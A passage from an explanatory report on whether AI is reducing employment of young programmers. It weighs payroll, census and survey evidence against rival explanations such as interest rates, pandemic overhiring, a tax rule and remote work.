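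In Ide's model, automation can eventually leave output lower than it would have been, even if every novice keeps a job. Each expert needs several novices for routine work, and novices acquire the skill of the expert they work for. They have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so they can offer only their labour in exchange for this training. When machines take over some of the routine work, the best experts hire fewer novices. The others go to weaker experts, learn less and later become weaker mentors themselves. Employment statistics would not reveal this loss of skill. In Ide's illustrative example, output rises by 68% at once but falls below its original path after three periods, with a full career lasting two.

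The result can reverse if the best experts use AI to run many more projects, each with its own novices. Ide also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of AI pushing novices towards weaker mentors, though there is better evidence that mentors matter. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that younger engineers at a Fortune 500 firm received more feedback and later wrote better code if they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. Other employers were more likely to hire them away, as Becker would have predicted.

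A shortage of seniors would take years to appear. In a hypothetical profession with 1,000 seniors, 40 leave each year and 40 juniors with five years' experience replace them. If firms cut junior hiring by 30%, they save money immediately, and the number of seniors doesn't change for five years. After that, only 28 juniors a year are ready for promotion, and fifteen years after the cut 880 seniors remain. That may be too few, or it may be enough if AI can do much of the seniors' work by then. No single firm has much reason to prepare for the shortage, since it would pay to train juniors whom its rivals could then hire.

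Governments could share the cost of training. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Garicano. Trainees could also agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, though Kellogg Insight notes that this is expensive for them.

### What developers say

Two small interview studies from 2026 suggest how this works in practice. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Most said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and making mistakes. They generally used it only for work they could check, but one let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed the error, and the team had to undo the work. Twelve of the 13 had largely stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something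 and instead asked about design or the company's rules.

Bastos and Ribeiro see a paradox in employers increasingly wanting juniors who can judge code, when people used to acquire that judgment by writing it. Their participants came from personal contacts and LinkedIn, and one researcher did the analysis. All of them had already found a job or internship, so the study leaves out people who couldn't find one. Most participants thought it had become harder to enter the profession, but the study can't separate AI's effect from that of the general slump in hiring.

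For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight "juniors" in South Korea. The juniors were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers. A startup founder had dismissed many junior engineers in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. The founder doubted that a junior could do anything better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription, but also called the question of who would become the next senior "a serious problem". The students described a similar pressure at university. One tried to do assignments without AI but gave up because classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect marks.

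Yu and Moon recruited all 14 interviewees through their own networks, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. South Korea is also unusual because workers there use AI heavily and existing employees have strong job protection, so cutbacks fall more heavily on newcomers.

Some employers in the study had not taken work away from juniors. An engineer at a large company said that its juniors still did much the same work, now with help from AI. An engineer at a mid-sized company said that a team there starts newcomers on a fix as small as adding a missing full stop, which they take through review and release themselves. Later they have to find and solve a problem on their own. Both companies were preserving a way for juniors to learn, but neither engineer described hiring more juniors to avoid a future shortage.

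## Are young workers losing ground in programming and other technical jobs?

In the United States, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen since late 2022 in programming and other occupations where AI can do much of the work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has mostly held steady or grown. This pattern is consistent with AI taking over beginners' tasks, but it could have other causes, and its size varies considerably between data sources.

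### What the payroll records cover

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to track monthly employment through June 2026. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the version described here is the August 2026 revision.

They keep only firms with records for every month since January 2021, so that employment doesn't seem to rise or fall because ADP has won or lost a client. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They then rank occupations by AI exposure, using the half-weight version of the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, and divide them into fifths. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes dishwashers, plumbers and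 home health aides.

About 30% of the workers have no job title on record. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in missing titles where they can, using the same person's earlier or later records. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was 12% below its November 2022 level when these titles are filled in, and 8% below when they are not.

### The 19% shortfall

The headline figure compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the more exposed occupations had about 89 at the end, instead of the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others.

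0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

Of the 21 missing workers, 11 represent a fall in employment and 10 represent growth that didn't happen. The second figure is less certain because it assumes that without AI, offices would have hired young people as fast as warehouses and care agencies did.

Total employment among young workers fell by about 2%, so the shortfall doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. The exposed occupations accounted for about 57% of the age group's employment in November 2022. Employment then fell 11% in those occupations and rose 10% in the others, which left the total at 0.57 × 0.89 + 0.43 × 1.10 = 0.98 of its earlier level. Every older age group grew, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40. Total employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 4%, so there is no sign of mass displacement across the economy.

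The shortfall has widened from 15% in July 2025. The lower figures sometimes given in press reports come from earlier versions of the study and measure something else. The November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% relative decline from a statistical model that compares occupations within the same firm, to remove the effect of a bad year for the firm as a whole. The revised study still finds declines with that model, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved their data processing. That weakens the case somewhat, because young office workers may have been concentrated in struggling firms, and the within-firm model accounts for this while the 19% figure does not.

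### Young software developers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three researchers work, publishes a monthly dashboard based on the same payroll data. It shows that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since ChatGPT's release, while employment has fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown in the rest. The pattern is similar for customer service representatives. Among home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

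The general pattern barely changes when computer occupations are excluded. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that a slump in technology hiring can't explain their results.

That is a good answer for exposed occupations in general, but not for programmers. AI could be taking work from young clerks while young developers suffer mainly from the end of the hiring boom. Software firms advertised for staff at a record rate in early 2022, so a count that starts that November includes unusually many newly hired beginners at the outset.

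Pay has changed much less than employment. Across occupations, trends in base pay differ little by age or exposure to AI, and starting pay for young recruits has no obvious relationship with exposure. For a while, young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers', perhaps because firms cut their lowest-paid junior jobs, which raised the average for those who remained. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of what a software firm offers.

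### Experienced workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimate, for each age group, how much more slowly employment grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They base these estimates on a smaller set of firms with records going back to January 2018.

| Age | Difference in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 |
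| 26–30 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. In the larger set of firms with records since 2021, the gap for workers aged 26 to 30 is also significant, at 7.4 points, so the damage may extend to workers over 25.

The change has come through hiring. Separations have become rarer since 2022 for workers of every age. Among young workers, they fell at least as much in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed fifth, which suggests that firms were not dismissing young programmers and clerks in large numbers. Hiring rates also fell across all groups, but for young workers they fell further in exposed occupations.

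The contrast between age groups is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks, because any cut in hiring would shrink the youngest group first. A firm might have 25 workers at each age from 22 to 25, with nobody quitting and every recruit aged 22. Each year 25 people turn 26 and leave the age group. If the firm cuts recruitment from 25 to 20 a year, the group shrinks from 100 to 95 after one year and to 80 after four, while the number of older workers is the same as it would have been without the cut. This would happen whether the firm cut hiring because of AI or because borrowing had become expensive.

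A general hiring freeze could also hit exposed occupations harder. Many of them require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, while warehouse and kitchen workers often start at 18 and already have jobs by 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap is similar among jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. This answers the point about age of entry fairly well, but not the broader one about freezes.

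### Automation and complementary use

If AI is responsible, employment should have suffered most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Asking Claude to format a document or pasting in one error message after another until a script runs counts as automation. Asking for an explanation, having Claude check one's own work or refining a draft with it counts as complementary use.

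Employment growth for young workers was weaker in occupations with more automation use. Where automation use was one standard deviation higher, growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. The gap was 3.6 points for those aged 26 to 30 and less than one point for those over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it was associated with 2.4 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49. Later data on Claude use gave similar results.

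Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this pattern as their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting employment. AI explains it better than high interest rates do, since there is no obvious reason that high rates would spare occupations where people use Claude to check their work. But the usage data date from 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline, so they can't show that automation came first. The categories are also crude for programming, because they count an hour spent debugging a script with Claude as automation even though the person is still doing a good deal of the work.

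Differences between states also fit an effect of AI. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. By region, the decline ranged from 7% in the South to 21% in the West. But the West also has many of the technology firms that over-hired during the boom, so geography doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of over-hiring very well.

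### A gap that was already moving

The exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT. The pandemic hit in-person jobs hardest, so among young workers the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30 points.

Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic gain, and most of that reversal had happened by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped there, whereas the decline continued for more than three years and took the gap about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. This argument is strong against the claim that the figures show only the pandemic gain unwinding, but weaker against slower changes that might have begun around 2020, such as the spread of remote work, because there was no reason for those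 to stop in 2022 either.

### Is education a rival cause?

The most serious doubt arises because occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates, so a general decline in demand for young graduates would look much like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 while holding other characteristics of occupations constant.

| Held constant | Difference in growth, most against least exposed fifth | Standard error |
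|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.179 | 0.036 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | 0.041 |
| Working from home | −0.152 | 0.046 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | 0.053 |
| All three | −0.080 | 0.057 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimate, and controlling for working from home changes it slightly. Controlling for education halves it, to 9.1 percentage points, which is significant only by a lenient standard. With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. The gap may still exist, because the standard error implies a 95% range from about −0.19 to +0.03, which includes both zero and the original estimate.

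Which figure to believe depends on why education matters. School closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In either case, the smaller figure, which holds education constant, would be the better one. But AI is especially good at the codified knowledge that universities teach. If employers need fewer graduates because AI now supplies some of that knowledge, holding education constant would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

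It is hard to decide between the two with these data, because there are few suitable occupations to compare. In the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation. Where at least 70% of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall, by similar amounts regardless of exposure. Where fewer than 30% have one, young workers' employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed.

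Poor preparation among graduates can't easily explain the second result, so education is unlikely to be the only cause. The first result matters more to someone who intends to go to university anyway, because it suggests that young people in graduate occupations less exposed to AI have not been doing much better than those in programming or accounting.

### A weaker pattern in national surveys

Firms in the ADP sample are larger than average, employ more people in occupations exposed to AI, and have all been in business since at least January 2021. If young programmers who would once have joined a bank now join new firms, the sample includes the loss of jobs at banks but misses the jobs added at new firms.

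The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households, can be used to check the ADP data up to 2024. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Most of the disagreement between the ADP data and the survey comes from education, health care and public administration, where exposed occupations grew much faster than unexposed ones in the survey. Changes to the survey's population weights in 2024 may account for part of that. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. These sectors employ at least half of all software developers, so the ADP figures are probably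 more reliable for programming than for the whole economy.

Unemployment figures don't show a crisis either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined the Current Population Survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change that conclusion. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because graduates who work in shops instead of programming jobs still count as employed.

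### The latest monthly figures

From ChatGPT's release to April 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 shrank by an average of 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by an average of 2.0% a year in the least exposed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). In June, their employment in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower than a year earlier, according to ADP Research. In July the annual fall was 3%, the 34th month of contraction in a row, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*.

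In both months, employment of young workers in the least exposed jobs was flat over the year. Because this employment had stopped growing, the gap was widening more slowly, by three or four points a year instead of nearly six. Young people who avoided exposed occupations in 2026 were no longer moving into a growing part of the job market.

The July figures also show a possible sign of trouble for slightly older workers. Employment of workers aged 26 to 30 fell by 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8% in the least exposed. The fall may have happened because the people whom firms did not hire at 22 in 2022 and 2023 would now be reaching this age group, as in the recruitment example. Firms may also be hiring fewer people in their late twenties.

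In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October update, young women's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 5.4% over the past year, while young men's fell by 3.1%. But young women's employment also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, where young men's grew by 1.1%. Most of the recent decline for women therefore has little to do with exposure. Over the longer period, exposure has reduced young women's employment more than young men's, mainly because 44% of young women work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of young men.

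### Government records of hiring

There is also evidence for a fall in hiring beyond ADP's clients. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link workers to their employers. The records do not include occupations, so Tucker ranks each combination of industry and state by its exposure to AI and follows workers aged 22 to 24 in each.

In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, hiring of young workers fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. After statistical adjustment, employment in this age group fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. As in the ADP data, employment fell mainly because hiring did. The fall in hiring appeared in most sectors, although a handful dominate the most exposed group.

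By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but the number of hires had recovered less, because the rate divides hires by the number of people employed, and that number had fallen. For example, if an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 100 in a quarter, its hiring rate is 10%. If it later has 880 young workers and hires 88, the rate is still 10%, but it has hired twelve fewer people.

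Tucker also estimates how much of the decline came from interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. In the past, industries with high exposure to AI have not been especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Even so, such changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment through the second quarter of 2025. A quarter of the 12% fall would be about three percentage points. Tucker finds no evidence that monetary policy explains the sudden drop in hires.

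The suddenness is also hard to explain by AI. In December 2022, ChatGPT had been out for only days and no coding agents were on sale, so firms could hardly have handed much junior work to AI. Some may have hired less because they expected to need fewer people, but most are unlikely to have reacted so fast. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

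When ChatGPT was released, hiring to replace people who had left fell abruptly for young workers relative to older workers in the same industries. A general slump in those industries would not obviously cause this difference, though employers short of money may well cut back on hiring beginners first.

The ADP data suggest a later date. In an earlier update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the earlier declines probably had causes other than AI. Many more firms were using AI at work by 2024, so this timing fits an effect of AI better than an immediate fall would.

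### What each source can show

Only the ADP data identify workers by occupation, so only they can be used to count young programmers. Tucker's records group workers by industry, so a receptionist at a software company is classed as exposed, while a programmer at a hospital is classed with other hospital workers. Mixing occupations this way probably makes any effect of exposure look smaller, and it means the 12% and 19% figures measure different things. The ADP data also run a year beyond Tucker's ten quarters.

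The government records are better evidence of whether young workers' employment fell nationwide, because they don't depend on which firms use one payroll company and they include employers that started after 2021. If young workers had just moved from ADP's clients to new firms in the same industry and state, Tucker would not have found a fall in their employment. The fall is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of ADP's sample, even if the sample exaggerates its size.

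*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026) reports that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. But totals can hide losses among young workers. In the ADP sample, total employment also grew while employment of young people in exposed occupations fell.

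## What besides AI could explain the decline?

Several other changes could have reduced hiring of young programmers around the time AI arrived. A good explanation has to fit three facts. Job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT. Employment then fell among workers in their early twenties but mostly held up among their older colleagues. The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations was still widening in mid-2026.

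### Higher interest rates

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate increases in forty years. When borrowing is expensive, firms put off projects that take years to pay for themselves, including much software development.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that rising interest rates explain the decline better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has a commercial interest in the answer. They analysed more than 238 million US job advertisements and found that advertising in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional and technical services, which the economists consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital, compared with less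 than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also compared job advertisements by seniority. Junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel, and junior ones stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior vacancies should have fallen more. The New York Federal Reserve found a similar result in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). Even an equal cut in hiring at every level shrinks the youngest age group first. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that a one-year hiring freeze would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter.

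However, job advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring. Payroll records show that hiring rates for young workers fell more in occupations exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling.

The main problem with this explanation is that the employment gap kept growing as interest rates stabilised and then fell. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, such as construction. Tucker, using government records, attributed at most a quarter of young workers' relative losses to monetary policy. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure of interest-rate sensitivity is weak for software because it comes from before 2020, doesn't distinguish young workers and mainly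 reflects industries that produce goods.

### Benefit claims and LinkedIn profiles

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft helped to fund, provides the most detailed evidence on timing. The study combines monthly unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures to estimate "unemployment risk", the probability that a worker in a given occupational group is claiming benefits.

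The risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

Frank and colleagues then compared the advantage with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. One of their models implies that

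log₁₀(risk in a fully exposed occupation ÷ risk in an unexposed one) = −0.467 + 0.075 × interest rate in percent

Exposed workers' risk is 66% lower when the interest rate is zero, but only 19% lower when it is 5%. Once a model includes this relationship between interest rates and exposed workers' risk, adding a separate effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more. In models that omit the relationship, ChatGPT seems to have done a lot of damage.

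These data can't separate the two causes very well, because the interest rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release. The change in early 2022 was also not specific to exposed work. Frank and colleagues found an abrupt shift in unemployment risk in April 2022 in all five groups of occupations, ranked by exposure, including the least exposed. Benefit claims also mostly leave out graduates who have never had a job, so claims might hardly change if firms stopped hiring beginners because of AI.

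To include graduates, Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles from a set of about 10.6 million. For first jobs started in a given month, they compared each graduating class's share of those in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of the total. A class that took 5% of all first jobs and 6% of those in the most exposed occupations would be over-represented in those occupations by 20%.

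The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly the same path: they were over-represented in jobs exposed to AI for the first four months after graduation, and this advantage faded by about the sixth month. The classes of 2021, 2022 and 2023 did worse. For the first two, the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release and changed little afterwards. The least exposed jobs had no such shortfall, but better-paid jobs did, so employers may have become less willing to hire graduates for good jobs in general.

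Recent graduates also seemed to take longer than their peers to find exposed jobs, but only because there was less data on the latest classes. When Frank and colleagues followed every class for the same 12 months, 2023 graduates who entered exposed jobs still found them faster than their peers did.

The study is strong evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline. It is much weaker evidence about why the decline continued, because the LinkedIn data end in December 2024, before coding agents were widely available.

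### Did exposed skills lose their value?

If AI had made skills such as coding and writing redundant, graduates who had studied them most should have fared worst in the job market. Frank and colleagues tested this using about three million university syllabi. They measured how closely each programme's learning objectives matched tasks that AI can speed up, and linked the results to the first jobs of 1.26 million graduates.

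Before ChatGPT, a more exposed curriculum made practically no difference to pay or to the length of the job search. After ChatGPT, graduates with more exposed curricula had very slightly higher first-job pay and very slightly shorter searches. For each standard deviation increase in curricular exposure, pay was 0.007 standard deviations higher and the search was 0.019 standard deviations shorter.

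Frank and colleagues' coefficients suggest that, in highly exposed occupations, a small pay disadvantage associated with a more exposed curriculum almost disappeared after ChatGPT's release, although they describe this as the clearest benefit for pay. In a job one standard deviation more exposed than average, a more exposed curriculum was associated with pay 0.020 standard deviations lower before ChatGPT and 0.005 lower afterwards. Meanwhile, the extra pay that graduates earned by entering exposed occupations shrank by about 70%. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that this is consistent with an effect of AI, although a slump in technology hiring could also have caused it.

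The syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, and students who choose technical courses may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, the results show no sign that learning to program had become a handicap by the end of 2024.

### Overhiring during the pandemic

Firms that hired too many people in 2021 and early 2022 would need fewer recruits for some time afterwards. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 programmers but has 1,200. If 10% leave each year and it hires 50 a year, half the number it would normally need, it is back to about 1,000 after three years. If only 7% leave each year, it still has almost 1,080 after four. Fewer people have been leaving their jobs since 2022, which could have prolonged the effect of overhiring on recruitment.

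A correction in technology hiring is a good explanation for part of the fall in employment among programmers, though it can't explain the losses outside computer occupations. But firms with too many programmers would be unlikely to add experienced ones, and employment of older developers has grown since 2022. Some of that growth may just be people moving into older age groups.

### The tax rule on software costs

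Until 2022, American firms could deduct the whole cost of research and development, including software developers' pay, from their taxable income in the year they spent it. From 2022, a provision of a 2017 tax law made them spread the deduction for domestic research over six tax years, with 10% in the first, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth. For engineers abroad, the period was 15 years, according to LeadDev's *What the end of Section 174 means for software developer hiring* (2025).

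The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives the example of a firm that had $1 million in revenue and paid its developers $1 million. The firm made no profit, but under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 of that pay in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in tax on $900,000 of taxable profit. A small firm might have to borrow the money or dismiss a developer.

*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) measured the effect by comparing firms whose financial year ended in December 2022, which the rule already covered, with firms whose year ended one to three months earlier. Research spending fell by about 4.5% on average, and by 11.6% at the most research-intensive firms. Firms with plenty of cash largely kept up their research and cut share buybacks and other investment instead. Many firms had not prepared for the rule because they expected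 Congress to repeal it.

Nobody seems to have measured how many programming jobs this tax rule eliminated. Cowx and colleagues' figures suggest a modest effect for firms that could afford the wait, because those firms still got the whole deduction eventually and the delay raised the after-tax cost of research by about 4.5%. The rule took effect in 2022, which fits the timing of the decline, but it gave firms no particular reason to avoid beginners and would hardly have affected customer service jobs. Congress has since allowed firms to deduct domestic research costs immediately again, for tax years beginning after 31 December 2024, according to Britton (2025), in *What will be the impact of Section 174 in 2026?*. The gap in young workers' employment widened despite this change.

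### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work could hurt beginners in two ways. They learn less when they rarely sit beside experienced colleagues, which makes them less worth hiring. And a firm that has learned to manage people at a distance may find it easier to hire in a country with lower wages. Both effects would be gradual and could have continued through 2026, so remote work fits the widening gap better than interest rates do.

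The evidence conflicts on how much working from home explains the decline. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that AI exposure predicted much less of the shift away from junior workers once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, and exposure still predicted a fall in young workers' share of new hires. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler used a data company's rating of each job's seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used workers' ages.

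Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at occupations that people can't easily do from home. Among these, young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs with high exposure to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist, than in less exposed ones. Remote work and offshoring are unlikely to explain that difference, but they remain plausible explanations for programming, which people can do from almost anywhere. The tax rule should have discouraged offshoring, however, because firms had to wait much longer to deduct the pay of engineers abroad.

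### Few openings, and more graduates to fill them

American employers have been hiring little and dismissing few people, which protects those who already have jobs but makes it harder for others to find one. LinkedIn data cited by Iscenko and Curto Millet show that in July 2025 entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic level and overall hiring was 18% below. The difference is small enough that a general slowdown could account for much of beginners' trouble. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, similarly finds that unemployment has risen about as much since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) as in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points).

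A general slowdown doesn't explain why young people's employment grew for several years in occupations less exposed to AI while it fell in more exposed ones, even among jobs that don't require a degree.

Meanwhile, the number of computer science graduates has risen steeply. In a guest post for the research group Employ America, Raderman argues that employers have more graduates to choose from. Recent graduates have generally had higher unemployment than the rest of the workforce since late 2018, long before generative AI. By 2023, unemployment was higher than before the pandemic among computer science graduates but lower among graduates in mathematics and accounting, which are also highly exposed to AI.

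The growing number of graduates helps explain why each of them finds it harder to get a job, but not why employment of young developers has fallen by about a fifth. A larger supply of applicants should, if anything, increase the number employed, perhaps at lower pay. Since employment has fallen instead, employers must want fewer young developers than before.

### How well each explanation fits

| Explanation | Decline began in early 2022 | Losses mainly among the young | Gap still widening in mid-2026 |
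|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Good fit | Partial | Poor |
| Pandemic overhiring | Good fit | Partial | Partial |
| Tax rule | Good fit | Poor | Poor |
| Remote work and offshoring | Partial | Good fit | Good fit |
| General lack of hiring | Good fit | Good fit | Partial |
| More graduates | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| AI | Poor | Good fit | Good fit |

The ratings are judgments, and a cause can be real without fitting every column. AI is a poor fit for the start of the decline. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that almost half of the fall in employment among young software and customer service workers recorded in the first version of the payroll study had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with the data protection that large companies require, did not go on sale until that August.

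Expensive borrowing and the end of the hiring boom therefore most likely started the decline, and AI probably became a more important cause from about 2024, when the tools were better and more firms used them. SIEPR also considers AI's direct influence more plausible from 2024. Remote work may have contributed throughout. No study has yet shown how much of the decline each factor caused.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

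Companies often name AI as the reason for job cuts. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month across all occupations, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Such statements can exaggerate AI's role. A company that hired too many people or is short of money may blame AI for job cuts because adopting new technology sounds better to investors. Critics call this "AI washing". A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI equipment, not because AI can do the work. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive said 14,000 job cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", although he had earlier said that AI would reduce the company's need for staff.

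The monthly figures also vary too much to measure what AI can do. Lichtenberg reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, but a few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and employers' explanations change with the economy. Market and economic conditions have now overtaken AI as the most common reason given for cuts in 2026.

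The count can also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Most of the decline among young workers came from reduced hiring, and a graduate who can't find a first job because of AI is not included in the 208,000. In June 2026, Goldman estimated from its own model that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average number of layoffs attributed to AI. An earlier Goldman analysis, reported in Fortune (2025), found that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others.

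Some firms have had to reverse their cuts. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that the Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that the company had relied too much on a chatbot. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had not worked as well as expected. Nobody knows how common such reversals are. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Forrester, which says that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI and expects them to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, using workers abroad or at lower pay.

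These reversals may not help new graduates much. Ford wanted experienced workers, and Bussewitz found that other employers were rehiring for human oversight, quality control and knowledge of how the organisation works. Beginners have had little chance to gain that knowledge, and jobs that move abroad don't help graduates in the United States.

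## What happened to hiring at firms that adopted AI coding tools?

If AI reduced the demand for junior programmers, firms that adopted AI tools should have cut junior hiring more than similar firms that didn't. Checking this requires records of which firms adopted the tools and when. Studies of exposed occupations lack these records. The best records available suggest that GitHub Copilot reduced the hiring of junior software engineers at large firms, but nobody has measured the size of the effect precisely. Danish researchers who studied chatbots found no such effect.

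### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

Firms choose whether to buy a new tool, and early buyers tend to differ from other firms before they buy it. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 firms based in the Americas and Europe that were already GitHub customers. By mid-2025, 62% had bought Copilot. In the year to September 2022, before the corporate version went on sale, these eventual adopters grew their workforces by 10.5%, compared with 5.4% at the other firms. The adopters had also hired technical staff at an unusually high rate during the 2021 boom, and that hiring was already slowing in 2022.

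A history like this can make AI seem both harmful and beneficial even if it had no effect. For example, suppose two hypothetical firms each start with 1,000 programmers and lose 100 a year. During a two-year boom, the firm that later adopts AI hires 200 a year and the other hires 120. When the boom ends, both hire 100 a year, and AI affects neither firm.

| | Future adopter | Other firm |
|---|---|---|
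| Yearly hires during the boom | 200 | 120 |
| Yearly hires afterwards | 100 | 100 |
| **Change in hiring** | **−50%** | **−17%** |
| Average workforce during the boom | 1,100 | 1,020 |
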